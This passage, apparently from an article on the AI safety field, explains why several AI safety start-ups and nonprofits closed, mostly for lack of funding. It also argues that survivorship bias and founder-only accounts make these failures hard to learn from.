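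An earlier start-up, AISafety.com, had a similar problem. Its founder, who began planning it in 2021, wrote in *Retrospective* that "rapid advancements in large language models" were a main reason it failed. Both projects were vulnerable because they tried to build products from a technology that much richer companies were improving every few months.

Two other groups closed for lack of money, though neither did technical research. Arkose tried to interest experienced machine-learning researchers in safety, and spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Of the 52% who gave feedback right after their first call, 78% said it had sped up their involvement, which is about 41% of everyone who had a call if those who didn't reply are counted as unaffected. Arkose applied to all the major funders in its area and got "very little feedback from funders, and frequently none at all".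 It guessed that funders might fear putting off senior researchers with clumsy outreach.

The Center for AI Policy, founded in June 2023, lobbied the US Congress for strict safety laws. Its director, Green-Lowe, wrote in 2025 that it had been "unable to get funding from traditional donors" and had 30 days left. It closed soon afterwards. A former colleague thought funders held lobbying groups to too high a standard, but admitted the centre had hired too quickly and put people in unsuitable jobs.

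The Long-Term Future Fund, an early supporter of Leake and Timaeus, is closing. It says that other grantmakers now run large programmes in the same areas, and that some funders are considering how to spend billions of dollars. These funders will help someone who needs $50,000 only if they are willing to assess small applications.

### Why the failures are hard to see

Few closures from these years have a public explanation. The first version of the 2025 count omits Arkose and the Center for AI Policy, although both had announced their troubles by then. Other groups may have stopped updating their websites. Founders who hope to apply for grants again have a reason not to criticize funders in public, and people who have just lost their jobs may not want to spend weeks writing about it.

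Some strategies look safer than they are when organizations that did not survive are missing from the record. Timaeus began with $142,000, published results, and eventually became part of the much larger Resolution. Someone who knew only that story might conclude that a small grant gives a good team enough time to prove itself. Coordinal began with $125,000, and Mehta drew nearly the opposite conclusion from its experience. Two cases cannot settle whether a small grant is enough, and the groups differed in many other ways.

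Where explanations for a closure exist, they come almost entirely from founders. Most organizations end by running out of money, whatever went wrong earlier, so founders will often name that as the cause. Funders could confirm or correct these accounts, but they rarely publish why they rejected an application.

The incubators' figures have the same weakness, because it is easier to report money raised than work completed. Coordinal raised a six-figure sum, so it would count among the successful majority on Catalyze's website.
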